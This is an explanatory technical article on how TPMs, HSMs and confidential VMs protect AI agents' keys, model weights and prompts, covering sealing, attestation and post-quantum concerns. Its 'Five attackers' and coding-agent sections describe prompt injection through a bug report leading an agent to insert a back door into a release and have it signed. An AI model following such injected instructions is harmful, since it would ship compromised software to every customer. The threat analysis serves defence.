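# Trusted execution and TPM-backed keys for AI systems: what the hardware protects and where secrets still leak

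## What the hardware protects, and which secrets an AI system holds

Trusted hardware loosely means chips and processor features that keep cryptographic keys, or whole running programs, out of reach of the other software on a machine. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small chip, or firmware acting as one, that creates and uses keys and records what software the machine loaded. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a feature of the main processor that shields a running program's code and data from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Most business laptops and servers have a TPM, which is commonly used for disk encryption. TEEs are used mainly by cloud customers who want to rent a computer without letting its owner read their data.

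AI developers and operators have reasons to want both trusted execution and TPM-backed keys, because AI systems hold several kinds of secrets. A language model that runs as an agent, taking actions through software tools, needs credentials to push code or publish a package. The model's weights are billions of learned numbers that a competitor or a foreign intelligence service might like to copy. Users also enter text that they would not want a cloud company's staff to read. How well the hardware can protect each secret depends largely on whether the secret can be used inside the hardware or has to pass through a program's memory, where other code may be able to read it.

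### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, such as 256 bits for the common SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so a hash can represent a file.

Public-key signatures use a pair of keys that a computer generates together. The signer uses the private key to turn the hash of a message into a signature. The owner can give the public key to anyone, who can then use it to check that the signature came from the matching private key and that the message has not changed since. A valid signature proves that somebody used the private key on that message, but not who did or whether the key's owner wanted it.

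### Chips that hold keys

The Trusted Computing Group, which publishes the TPM standard, describes the TPM as a hardware root of trust, a component that the rest of the system has to rely on to behave correctly. A TPM can generate a key pair internally and make the private key non-exportable. Software can then send the chip a hash and get a signature back, but no command returns the private key in plaintext.

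The TPM also records which software runs at startup. Each piece of startup software computes a hash of the next piece, called a measurement, and sends it to the TPM before running that piece. The TPM combines each measurement with the current value of a platform configuration register (PCR), so software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value. The TPM can later sign the register's contents for a remote party. It can also seal a secret, which means releasing it only when the register's contents match expected values.

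None of this stops bad software from running. The US National Security Agency's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) calls the TPM "an observer by design". A boot loader, kernel or outside verifier has to query it and act on the answer. If nobody queries it, the TPM records a compromised boot but does nothing to stop it. A TPM also can't run its owner's program, because it offers only a fixed set of commands.

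TPMs come in three forms. A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard. It often has better tamper protection and stronger certification, but an attacker with probes can read the signals on the wires that connect it to the processor. An integrated TPM sits inside the processor or another large chip, where eavesdropping is much harder, but it may have weaker certification and be more exposed to side channels (information that leaks through, for example, timing or power use). NSA does not say which is better. A virtual TPM is software alone, so its strength depends on where that software runs. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, reports that some cloud companies run it next to the hypervisor, the program that creates and manages virtual machines. The customer cannot verify a TPM placed there, and the cloud company's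 own software can reach its keys.

A hardware security module (HSM) also holds keys, but in a sturdier device. NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* defines it as a physical computing device that safeguards and manages keys and does cryptographic processing, and one version of the definition adds that it resists intrusion and shows signs of tampering. HSMs usually come as plug-in cards or network appliances that serve many machines. Microsoft describes the TPM as a low-cost processor that does many of the same things. For an agent that only needs signatures, the two are nearly interchangeable. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, developed a signing system against a software emulator of an HSM, then confirmed that it also worked on an Infineon TPM. Switching requires changing one configuration line, because both use the same programming interface,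 PKCS#11. Unlike a TPM, an HSM does not keep a record of what its host computer loaded.

### Processors that shield programs

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, defines a TEE as an environment where unauthorised parties cannot read or alter data in use, or alter the code. Those parties can include the operating system, the hypervisor, the system administrators and even the machine's owner.

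Most TEEs protect a workload's data by encrypting its memory. According to ANSSI, the processor reads encrypted data from the memory chips, decrypts it with a key specific to the running workload, computes on the plaintext internally, and encrypts the result before it leaves the processor. The memory keys stay in hardware that no software can read, so an administrator who copies the machine's memory gets ciphertext. Code running inside the TEE can still read the plaintext, even if the workload's owner didn't intend that code to be there.

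Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected part of a single application, and developers had to split their programs to use them. The most important form for AI is the confidential VM, which places a whole virtual machine inside a TEE, as with AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. Existing applications can run in it unmodified, but the TEE then contains an entire guest operating system, and a flaw in any part of that system can expose the rest. Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode with its own hardware identity, and Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the processor and GPU can encrypt the link between them, so that someone who taps the connection gets only ciphertext.

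Attestation lets a customer who cannot visit the machine tell a real TEE from an imitation. The processor measures the initial software as it loads, puts the measurement in a report with the processor model and firmware version, and signs the report with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The customer checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer's public certificate, then compares the measurement with the expected one. (A TPM can also attest, by signing its PCR values.) A valid report shows which code started, but not whether that code is trustworthy. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who hosts an agent in a TEE and correctly verifies it, while the agent sends every prompt to an outside company's model. That company can read the prompts even though nothing in the TEE has broken.

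According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's comparison, a typical TPM protects the confidentiality and integrity of "keys only" and cannot run arbitrary code, while a TEE protects general data and is programmable. The Consortium also notes that a TPM signs the data it receives but cannot guarantee that the data is correct. *Confidential computing and related technologies* (Sardar and Fetzer, 2023) calls the Consortium's definitions ambiguous, incomplete and even conflicting. The categories do overlap, since some integrated TPMs run in a TEE, but the distinction between guarding keys and running programs is good enough to work with.

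*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design not yet fully implemented, puts TPMs and TEEs on one scale of four assurance levels for agents' keys. Level 0 is a software key, level 1 a keystore without hardware isolation, level 2 a TPM or similar chip, and level 3 a TEE that also isolates the agent's code. That order makes sense for deciding how far to trust an agent as a whole, but it is less obviously right for the key alone. A bug in a program can leak a key that the program holds in TEE memory, whereas no bug in the agent can extract a non-exportable key from a sound TPM.

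### The secrets, and where each must be while in use

| Secret | What it is for | Can it stay inside hardware while in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent signing key | Signs commits, releases or login challenges | Yes, in a TPM or HSM |
| Actuator-command key | Authenticates commands to a device that acts physically, such as a brake or valve | Yes, in a TPM or HSM |
| Access token | A string that an agent sends to a service to show its rights | No, it appears in memory |
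| Weight-decryption key | Unlocks the encrypted file of model weights | Only until the decryption starts, then it appears in memory |
| Weights | The model itself | No, they fill processor and GPU memory |
| Prompts and outputs | What users and tools send in, and what the model produces | No, they appear in memory |

Signing suits a small chip because it moves little data. The chip receives a 32-byte hash and returns a signature. Signing a command to an actuator works the same way, although a slow chip may delay a brake command too long.

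Access tokens are harder to protect. Most are bearer secrets, so anyone who holds the string can use it from any machine. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) defines an API key, one such secret, as a static credential that authenticates a program or an AI agent to an outside service. The program has to send the string itself, so the string must be in memory at that moment, even if a TPM protected it on disk. Such tokens are common. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. It found that 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, while 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets services issue tokens with limited scope and an expiry date. One remedy is to tie the token to a cryptographic key, so that the service accepts the token only with proof that the sender holds the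 key. The token still passes through memory, but a thief who copies it gains little without the key, which can be kept in a TPM.

A key that decrypts model weights is handled much like a disk-encryption key. With Microsoft's BitLocker, the TPM checks the machine's recorded state and then releases the disk key to the host, which does the decrypting. A TPM is far too slow to decrypt hundreds of gigabytes of weights, so the host does that too. The TPM controls when the key is released but can't protect it afterwards. In a confidential VM, a remote server can instead send the key after attestation. The key is still held in memory, although that memory is encrypted.

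A model has to compute on its weights and prompts, so in practice they must be decrypted while in use. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, would avoid this in principle. However, the Confidential Computing Consortium rates its speed as low, compared with medium to high for a trusted execution environment (TEE), and Gloria Z reports that researchers seem to agree that TEEs are the more practical way to use models privately. Outputs are meant to leave the TEE, so whoever receives a model's answer sees it in plaintext, whatever the hardware does.

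### Five attackers

An attacker who can write text that the model reads needs no access to the machine. A bug report, web page or tool reply can contain instructions, and the model may follow them (prompt injection). If it does, the attacker acts through the agent, with whatever rights the agent has.

Malicious code running under the agent's user account is a more familiar threat. For example, the install script of a compromised software package can read the files the agent can, and it can often read the agent's memory and call the same TPM.

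An administrator or hypervisor controls the machine a VM runs on. Reshetova and Bilbao write in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that the Linux kernel's threat model historically covered attackers in ordinary programs and a limited set of outside attackers who come in through the network or ports such as USB. A kernel designed for that threat model trusts the host, which is unsafe in a confidential VM.

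Someone with physical access can open the case, probe the wires, or fit a small circuit between the processor and memory. A network observer can only watch encrypted traffic and note when messages pass and how large they are.

The table compares these five against the mechanisms without extra software. It separates copying a key from misusing it because the hardware protects against the two very differently.

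| Attacker | TPM or HSM, against copying a key | TPM or HSM, against misuse of a key | Confidential VM, against reading its memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Malicious code, same user | Protected | Not protected | Not protected, if the code runs inside the VM |
| Administrator or hypervisor | Protected, if the device is physical | Partly protected | Partly protected |
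| Physical access | Partly protected | Partly protected | Partly protected |
| Network observer | Protected | Partly protected | Partly protected |

Some of the "partly" entries need explaining. An administrator who boots altered software may be unable to use a key tied to particular PCR values, but one who logs in to a correctly booted machine can still send commands to the TPM. A network observer cannot request a signature, but could record one and resend it later unless the signed message contains a fresh value, such as a counter. The observer learns nothing directly from a confidential VM's encrypted connections, but can still learn something from the timing and volume of the traffic.

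The gap between marketing and evidence is widest in the entry for confidential VMs against an administrator. ANSSI concludes that the technology, which is sold as a way to keep out the host, will not withstand targeted, active attacks by a hostile administrator. It advises customers who fear such an administrator to change provider or use dedicated hardware. It still recommends confidential VMs as an added layer because they block the easy attack of reading memory.

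The documents differ on whether the hardware is meant to resist physical attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts basic ones as in scope, including pulling data from memory chips and monitoring the bus, and excludes only long, invasive work on the processor. ANSSI reports that the hardware vendors exclude all physical attacks from their security targets. A buyer should go by the vendor's document for the particular processor, because the Consortium's scope does not bind any product.

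The table omits the manufacturer because none of the protections it lists would help against them. As Gloria Z notes, anyone who has the chip's key, or can certify a new one, could in principle produce valid attestation reports for any software without having the chip.

### A coding agent that signs releases

Suppose a company runs an agent on its own model on a rented server, in a confidential VM with a GPU attached. The agent reads bug reports, changes the code, builds a package, signs it as an official release and uploads it.

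When the VM starts, the processor measures its software and signs a report. The company's remote key server checks the report and sends the key for decrypting the weights. The VM decrypts the weights in its memory and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link. The host's administrator can't read any of this directly, but any program inside the VM with enough privilege can. The same memory also holds the tokens for downloading source code and uploading packages, the bug reports, the source code in the prompts, and everything the model writes.

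In many current deployments, the signing key would be in that memory too. Sambrook and Sovio describe three common arrangements for agents' keys: plain files and environment variables, software vaults, and injection at run time into an isolated container. These differ considerably in how long the key is exposed and to whom, but all three at some point hold the raw key in memory that software can read.

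Moving the key into hardware is awkward on a rented machine. The cloud provider's virtual TPM may run beside the hypervisor, which would expose the key to the provider, the party that the confidential VM is meant to exclude. The company can avoid this by using an HSM that it controls and that the VM reaches over the network. The build program hashes the finished package, sends the hash to the HSM and attaches the signature that comes back. The HSM then has to authenticate the VM. Ideally it would check the VM's attestation report itself, but ANSSI found no product available in October 2025 that could do this. So the VM probably logs in with another credential, which is held in memory. If the company owned the server, it could use the motherboard's TPM and would not need the network login.

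If someone hides instructions in a bug report, the agent might follow them. It cannot reveal the signing key, because it has never had access to the key. But it can add a back door to the package and have the result signed, and every customer's computer will accept the signature. A malicious package that runs during the build could do the same and also read the tokens and perhaps the weights.

This agent has no actuator-command key, but the release key gives equivalent control if the package is firmware for a pump or car that installs any update with a valid signature.

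## Creating a TPM key and tying it to a known software state

A company that owns its server can keep its agent's release key in the TPM on the motherboard. Creating the key takes one command. Most of the work is proving to outsiders that the key is in a real TPM, limiting which software can use it, and making sure the company can continue operating when the motherboard fails.

### Seeds, and the keys that come from them

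A TPM has room for only a handful of keys, but it always keeps a few large random numbers called seeds, which never leave the chip and survive reboots. Software can send the TPM a template that lists an algorithm, a key size and the permitted uses, and the TPM computes a primary key from the seed and the template. The same seed and template always give the same key, so the owner can recover the key even after wiping the disk.

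Each seed starts a separate family of keys, called a hierarchy. The endorsement hierarchy identifies the chip, the storage hierarchy is for the machine's owner, and the platform hierarchy is for the machine's firmware, so applications don't use it.

The endorsement key (EK) comes from a published template, so the manufacturer and every later owner compute the same key. The manufacturer usually signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a TPM it made. In the standard setup, the EK can decrypt but not sign, to protect privacy. The EK stays the same for years, so signatures from it would let any two services work out that they were dealing with the same machine.

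The storage root key (SRK) only protects other keys. When software requests a new key under the SRK, the TPM generates a random key pair, encrypts the private half with a secret attached to the SRK, and returns the result as an encrypted blob. Software saves the blob on disk and loads it back into the TPM when it needs the key. One TPM can serve thousands of keys this way, although only a few fit in its memory at once. A thief who copies the blob can't use it on another machine, where loading it fails with an integrity error. A program on the original machine can load the blob but must still meet the conditions the owner set for using the key.

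An attestation key (AK) is a restricted signing key, normally created under the SRK, that signs data the TPM generates, such as a list of its current PCR values. This data always begins with a fixed marker, and a restricted key cannot sign outside data that begins with the same marker. Otherwise, malware could write a false list of PCR values and have the TPM sign it.

The agent's release key can't be restricted in this way, because it has to sign hashes that come from a build program. Somebody could therefore use it to sign a forged TPM statement, so a verifier should accept such statements only from a key it knows to be restricted.

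### Attributes that keep a key in the chip

Software chooses a key's attributes when it creates the key, and cannot change them later. These are the ones that matter most for a signing key:

| Attribute | When it is set | When it is not set |
|---|---|---|
| fixedTPM | The private key can never move to another TPM | The owner may be able to copy the key elsewhere |
| fixedParent | The key stays under the parent key that it started with | The owner may be able to wrap the key for a new parent |
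| sensitiveDataOrigin | The TPM generated the secret itself | The secret came from outside, so someone may have a copy |
| restricted | The key signs only what the TPM generated or checked | The key signs any hash that software sends |
| userWithAuth | A password is enough to use the key | Software has to satisfy the key's policy |

A non-exportable release key needs the first three. The TPM also computes a name for each key, a hash of its public key, attributes and policy. The integrity check on the blob covers the name, so if someone edits the attributes in the file on disk, the key won't load.

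An owner may attach a policy such as "only when the PCRs have these values" but leave the last attribute, userWithAuth, set and the key's password empty. Any program can then use the key with the empty password and skip the policy. This mistake is easy to miss because everything appears to work normally. An owner can check for it by booting a machine with deliberately altered software and trying to use the key. If the TPM still signs, the policy is having no effect.

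### Proving that a key is in a real TPM

The owner knows how the release key was created, but a certificate authority asked to certify it sees only the public key and the company's claim that a chip holds the private key. Anyone could generate a key pair in software and make the same claim.

The proof starts from the EK certificate. Since the EK cannot sign, the authority has to test it by giving it something to decrypt, in a procedure called credential activation:

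1. The machine sends the authority its EK certificate and the public part of its AK, including the attributes.
2. The authority checks that the certificate traces back to a TPM manufacturer, computes the AK's name for itself, and checks that the attributes are acceptable.
3. The authority picks a random secret and encrypts it so that recovering it takes both the EK's private key and the AK's name.
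4. The TPM decrypts the secret, but outputs it only if a key with that name is loaded in the same chip.
5. The machine sends the secret back. The authority now knows that one genuine TPM holds both keys.

The AK can sign, so the TPM uses it to sign a statement containing the release key's name. The authority checks the signature, recomputes the name from the release key's public part, and reads the attributes. It should reject a key that lacks fixedTPM or sensitiveDataOrigin, because a TPM can also produce a validly signed statement for an imported key.

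The proof identifies the TPM but not the computer it is in, so a dishonest host could pass the authority's challenge to a TPM in another computer and return its answer. Some device makers reduce this risk with a platform certificate, which ties the EK certificate to details such as the device's serial number. The authority still can't tell which programs can request signatures. To establish that, the owner has to tie the key to the software state recorded in the PCRs.

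### How a PCR gets its value

Software changes a PCR only by extending it, and the rule is:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two strings end to end. At power-on the usual boot registers contain only zeros.

Consider a boot with two steps. The firmware hashes the boot loader to get the measurement m1, extends the PCR with it, and starts the boot loader. The boot loader hashes the kernel to get m2, extends the PCR again, and starts the kernel. The register passes through two values:

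P1 = H(0 || m1)

P2 = H(P1 || m2)

As a toy example, suppose every value has two digits and the hash H joins two values and takes the remainder after division by 97. The boot loader's measurement is 41 and the kernel's is 58. The PCR starts at 00, goes to 41 (the remainder of 0041), and ends at 84 (the remainder of 4158). If someone alters the boot loader so that its measurement becomes 42, the PCR goes to 42 and then to 87, even though the kernel is the same. The order of measurement also matters, since measuring 58 before 41 gives 21.

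The toy hash also shows why the real one has to be strong. The altered boot loader is now running and can send any measurement. If it sends a false measurement of 55 for the kernel, the register ends at the remainder of 4255, which is 84, the value of a clean boot. Finding 55 took a line of arithmetic, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a number with SHA-256, so once a bad measurement is in the register, only a reboot removes it.

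Even with a secure hash, two weaknesses remain. The first code that runs at power-on takes measurements but is not itself measured, so malware that replaced it could report any values. The second weakness is that the PCR records only what the machine loaded, so if an attacker exploits a kernel flaw an hour after startup, the register still shows 84.

### Sealing a secret, and surviving an update

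To seal a secret, software gives it to the TPM along with a policy. In the simplest case, the policy is a hash representing a set of PCRs and their required values. The TPM encrypts the secret under the SRK and returns a blob, as it does for a key. Common TPMs limit the secret to 128 bytes, which is enough for a 32-byte key that decrypts model weights but too small for the weights themselves.

To get the secret back, software loads the blob and has the TPM evaluate the policy. The TPM computes the policy hash from its PCRs and compares it with the one in the blob. If they match, it outputs the secret. If they don't, it returns a policy error that doesn't identify which program changed.

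A legitimate update can make a sealed key unavailable. Suppose the owner sealed the weight key to the PCR value 84, and the vendor then fixes a bug in the boot loader. The new boot loader has a different measurement, so the PCR no longer ends at 84, and the TPM returns the same error it would for malware. Windows users see this as a BitLocker screen asking for a recovery key. On an unattended server, the model doesn't start after routine maintenance.

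The owner can unseal the secret before the update and seal it again to the value expected afterwards. This works if someone predicts the value correctly and nobody updates the firmware without warning. The owner can also choose PCRs that change less often. On a PC, PCR 0 covers the firmware code, PCR 4 covers the boot loader, and PCR 7 covers the settings of Secure Boot, which lets the machine start only software signed with accepted keys. A secret sealed to PCR 7 alone can still be unsealed after most updates, but any boot loader with an accepted signature can also unseal it, including an old one with known flaws.

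A signed policy is usually better for a fleet of machines. The company keeps a signing key away from the servers and seals the secret so that the TPM can release it under any policy signed with that key. Before an update, the company works out which PCR values the new software will produce and signs a policy for those values. After the update, the machine gives the TPM the new policy and its signature. The TPM checks that the PCRs match the policy and that the signature is valid, then releases the secret, which doesn't have to be sealed again. Linux's systemd supports this, so whoever builds a kernel image can ship the signed policy with it.

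Whoever controls the authority's key can approve any software, so that key needs at least as much protection as the secret. The signatures also don't expire, so an attacker could reinstall last year's vulnerable boot loader together with its signature. A counter inside the TPM that software can raise but never lower prevents this. The policy for version 5 can require that the counter be no higher than 5, and the owner raises it to 6 once version 6 works.

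### Keys that stay in and secrets that come out

An owner can put the same PCR condition on a signing key and on a sealed secret. When the machine meets the condition, the TPM keeps the signing key inside the chip but releases the sealed secret, such as an access token or a key for decrypting model weights, into RAM.

The difference is clearest after a break-in. Suppose malware controls the server for one night and the company removes it in the morning. The attacker still has the access token, so the company has to cancel it and issue another. The attacker also has the weight key and can decrypt any copy of the weights encrypted with it, including one stolen later. Re-encrypting the weights with a new key protects only copies made afterward. The attacker keeps any signatures made with the release key that night but can't make more. The company still has to find those signatures, and it needs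 a separate log to do so because a TPM doesn't normally record what it signs.

Where the remote service supports it, a key that never leaves the TPM is therefore a better choice than a secret that the TPM releases. If a package registry accepts client certificates for login, for example, the agent's machine can prove its identity with a TPM key instead of a token that could be stolen.

The weight key has to leave the TPM, but the boot software can limit when this happens. It unseals the key once, early in the boot, and then extends one of the PCRs in the policy with an arbitrary value. The PCRs no longer match the policy, so malware that arrives later can't get the key from the TPM until the next reboot, though it may still find a copy in memory.

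### Whom each kind of TPM makes you trust

All of these guarantees depend on the seeds staying secret, and the kinds of TPM differ in who could get at them.

| Kind | Where the seeds are | Who usually certifies the EK | Whom the owner has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | In a separate chip | The chip's maker | The chip's maker, and anyone who can reach the wires on the board |
| Firmware | In storage that the processor's protected mode controls | The processor's maker | The processor's maker, and whoever signs its firmware |
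| Virtual | In a file or in memory that the host software manages | The cloud provider, if anyone | The cloud provider and its administrators |

A firmware TPM shares a processor with much other code, and a flaw in the processor's protected mode can expose the TPM's seeds. But there are no wires between the TPM and the processor for an attacker to tap. A discrete chip seems safer for a server in a locked room, where remote attackers are the main worry. The case for a firmware TPM is stronger in a robot or roadside box that a stranger could open.

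A "non-exportable" key is less protected in a virtual TPM than in a physical one. The guest's software can't extract the key, but the provider could copy the file that holds the TPM's state and run a second TPM with the same seeds. Restoring a snapshot can also set a counter back, which undoes the protection against old policies. Customers who can trust the provider still get useful protection from malware inside the guest. Those who can't need a virtual TPM that runs inside a TEE, or a device of their own.

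### Backup, rotation and a dead motherboard

Nobody can back up a non-exportable key. If the motherboard fails, the blobs on the disk are useless, because no other chip has the seeds that protect them. With a firmware TPM, replacing the processor can have the same effect. Clearing any TPM, an option in many firmware menus, can also make the blobs useless because it replaces the storage seed.

To avoid depending on a signing key in one machine, the company creates a second release key in another machine's TPM, has both keys certified, and ships both public keys to customers from the start. If one machine fails, the other can sign new releases. Signatures from the failed machine remain valid because checking them requires only the public key.

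A sealed secret needs a backup outside the TPM, such as in an HSM or on paper in a safe, so that the company can seal it again on a new machine. PCR conditions don't protect that backup, so an attacker may find it easier to target than the TPM.

The TPM standard also allows keys that can be moved off the chip. The owner creates the key without the fixedTPM and fixedParent attributes and attaches a policy that allows export only under set conditions, such as encryption for one named backup TPM. The owner then has one public key to manage instead of two, but a remote verifier can no longer conclude from the attributes that a single chip holds the key and must also examine the policy.

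To rotate a key, the operator creates a new one, gets a certificate for it, and has verifiers accept both keys for a period. Deleting the old key's blob file does not reliably destroy the key, because any forgotten copy still loads on the same chip. Clearing the TPM destroys it, along with everything else under the storage hierarchy. In practice, the old key remains dangerous until verifiers stop accepting it, which is the hardest part to arrange if the verifiers are customers' devices.

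### Which algorithms the chips support

The Trusted Computing Group writes one main specification of everything a TPM could do and a separate profile for each type of device. According to the *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification*, the profile determines which commands and algorithms are mandatory on a given platform. A particular server's TPM may therefore lack a feature that is in the main specification.

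In *What do we do with keys?*, the security developer Garrett (2026) writes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256. RSA-2048 relies on the difficulty of factoring a 2,048-bit number. P-256 is an elliptic curve and relies on a different problem, which was thought to need much shorter keys for the same strength. RSA signing is much slower, which Garrett considers a problem if every network connection has to go through the chip. The delay would hardly matter for an agent that signs a few releases a day.

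A large quantum computer would break both. The US standards institute NIST has standardised replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures. The Trusted Computing Group's *New spec implements PQC measures to mitigate quantum attacks* (2026) announced in March that version 1.85 of the TPM 2.0 specification supports both algorithms, with ML-KEM available for endorsement keys and ML-DSA for attestation keys. The matching PC profile, version 1.07, also lets the chip exchange larger pieces of data with the processor, because an ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a P-256 signature.

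The Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) defines two labels that buyers will find. A "PQC-ready" TPM meets profile 1.07 now, while a "PQC-upgradable" one doesn't yet but can receive a secure update in the field. The update process itself must resist quantum attacks. If it relied on an old signature algorithm, anyone who broke that algorithm could install their own firmware in the TPM. In August 2026 the group was still preparing a certification programme, so buyers had to rely on the vendor's evidence. The group also warns that a ready TPM doesn't make the rest of the machine ready.

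Software support is ahead of hardware support. wolfSSL's *Full Release Overview* describes a firmware TPM with the eight new commands of version 1.85. Developers can use it to test their programs before they buy hardware. The Trusted Computing Group's *New guidance sets benchmark for true quantum-safe security readiness* (2026) advises owners of machines already in service to plan for the quantum risk, since device identities and attestation keys may have to stay secure for decades.

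### The December 2026 warning

That schedule assumed the threat was a future quantum computer. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had discovered mathematical flaws in part of the cryptography that internet security depends on. The companies do not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They say NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and the public faces no immediate threat, but they are moving their own systems to post-quantum algorithms by the first half of 2027.

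Outsiders have tried to work out the rest from NSA's December 2 advisory. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that NSA tells organisations to look for EdDSA signatures and for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but does not mention RSA there. Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic libraries, infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA and P-384 might do as a stopgap.

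Garrett similarly notes that NSA tolerates RSA-2048 in some old systems but makes no such exception for P-256, even though NIST estimates that P-256 is stronger, about equal to RSA-3072. He adds that the reason may be innocent, since NSA may know of old code that supports only RSA-2048 but of none that supports P-256 and not P-384.

Browser makers' actions make the innocent explanation less likely. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) reports that Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on March 15, 2027, though it will still accept P-256 keys from individual websites. It also relays a remark by the security writer Bruce Schneier that a reliable source told him P-256 was broken. Cloudflare's chief executive has warned about "anything that uses RSA" as well, according to *Prince* (Constantin, 2026). US agencies see no "immediate and widespread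 threat", according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). P-256 is under serious suspicion, but no official source has confirmed a break or said what resources it would take.

If P-256 is weak, making the private key non-exportable does not protect it, because an attacker can compute it from the public key without the chip. Hiding the public key does little to help either. Petersson explains that with ECDSA, the usual signature method on these curves, anyone who has a message and its signature can work out a short list of possible public keys.

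A weak curve would affect some TPM protections more than others. PCRs rely on hashes, and the blobs on disk rely on symmetric encryption, so a weak curve would not by itself expose a weight key sealed to plain PCR values. If the key were sealed to a signed policy instead, an attacker who computed the policy authority's P-256 private key could approve a malicious boot loader and have the TPM release the secret to it. Someone who computed a chip's P-256 endorsement key could imitate that chip in software and pass credential activation. Worse, someone who computed a manufacturer's certificate-signing key could certify TPMs that don't exist.

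The owner can create a new RSA-2048 release key on the same chip in a minute, but cannot replace the manufacturer's certificate or the key the chip uses to check its own firmware updates. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) lists NSA's advice to prioritize hardware roots of trust, because they may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition", and to plan for replacing hardware where necessary.

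None of this means that owners should move their keys out of hardware. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from a TPM costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. He argues that a weak key in hardware is probably still safer than a strong key on disk as long as breaking P-256 costs more than that, though he has no idea what the break costs. Petersson cites one outside guess of between 2^64 and 2^85 operations, down from about 2^128, and even the low end is an enormous computation. Garrett's argument seems right for an ordinary agent's login key, since malware can easily copy a key file from disk. It is weaker for a release key that millions of devices trust, because a government might pay a great deal for that key and could attack it without going near the server.

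Moving such a key to ML-DSA is the obvious remedy, but few TPMs can hold an ML-DSA key yet. Otto reports that a separate result published by Anthropic weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA without breaking them in practice, and that the company is now "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Valsorda finds the result reassuring because it suggests that the labs attacked these algorithms and could not find a stronger attack.

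An owner can avoid relying on either key alone by signing each release twice, with an RSA-2048 key in the TPM and an ML-DSA key in software. A forger would then have to break RSA and also either steal the software key or break ML-DSA. This works only if customers' devices require both signatures. A device that still accepts the old P-256 key by itself is as exposed as before.

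## Releasing secrets to a confidential virtual machine after attestation

A TPM can withhold a sealed secret until its machine is in the right state, but on a rented server the TPM is often software that the cloud provider runs. A model's owner can avoid relying on that TPM by keeping the key that decrypts the weights elsewhere and sending it only to a confidential VM that has shown which software it started with. A key broker is the program that stores the key and controls which VMs receive it.

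One reason to release a key only after attestation is to license a model to a customer who wants to run it in its own data centre. If the company that trained the model hands over the weights unencrypted, the customer can copy them and stop paying. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system in which the company hands over encrypted weights instead. The company gives the broker the key and a policy naming the software that may receive it, so the customer never gets the key, even though it owns the machine.

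### From launch to decrypted weights

The sequence below follows AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel's TDX differs in its details but works in much the same order.

1. The host loads the VM's image into memory. The processor hashes those memory pages and some information about them, and keeps the result, called the launch digest.
2. The VM starts, generates a new key pair and contacts the broker. The broker replies with a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
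3. The VM hashes the challenge together with its public key and asks the processor for a report. The processor copies that hash into a free field, adds the launch digest, and signs the whole report.
4. The broker checks that the signature traces back to AMD, that the firmware is recent enough, that the policy lists the launch digest, and that the hash matches the challenge and the public key.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the weight key with the VM's public key and sends it.
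6. The VM decrypts the weight key and uses it to decrypt the weights.

The challenge stops an attacker from reusing an old report. The security firm Trail of Bits found no such challenge when it audited WhatsApp's Private Processing, a Meta service that runs AI features such as message summaries in confidential VMs. According to the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), an attacker who broke into one of these VMs once could have saved its report and connection keys, then used them to run a fake server indefinitely. Meta now puts a random number from the client in every report.

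The firmware version check is also easy to get wrong. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains that AMD's processor derives its signing key from a secret in the chip and the version numbers of its firmware. AMD's certificate for that key states those versions. WhatsApp's client originally read the version from the attestation report, where compromised old firmware could write a higher number, but now reads it from the certificate.

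The security of the signature also depends on its algorithm. AMD signs these reports with the P-384 curve, but Intel signs TDX reports with P-256. If P-256 is as weak as outsiders infer from NSA's December advisory, someone with enough computing power could forge an Intel report without the processor.

The sequence exposes different things at different stages:

| Stage | What is in plaintext | Who could read it |
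|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights in storage | Only the file's size | Anyone with access to the storage |
| Key waiting at the broker | The weight key, in the broker's memory | The broker's operator, unless the broker also runs in a TEE |
| VM launch | The VM's image | The host, so the image must not contain secrets |
| Challenge and report | The challenge, launch digest and public key | Possibly the network, but none of it is secret |
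| Key delivery | The weight key, in the VM's memory | Privileged code in the VM |
| Decryption | The weights, in the VM's memory | Privileged code in the VM |
| Transfer to a GPU | The weights, in GPU memory but not on the link | Code that the VM runs on the GPU, and perhaps someone who can probe GPU memory |
| Answering users | Prompts and outputs, in both memories | The same code, and whoever receives the output |

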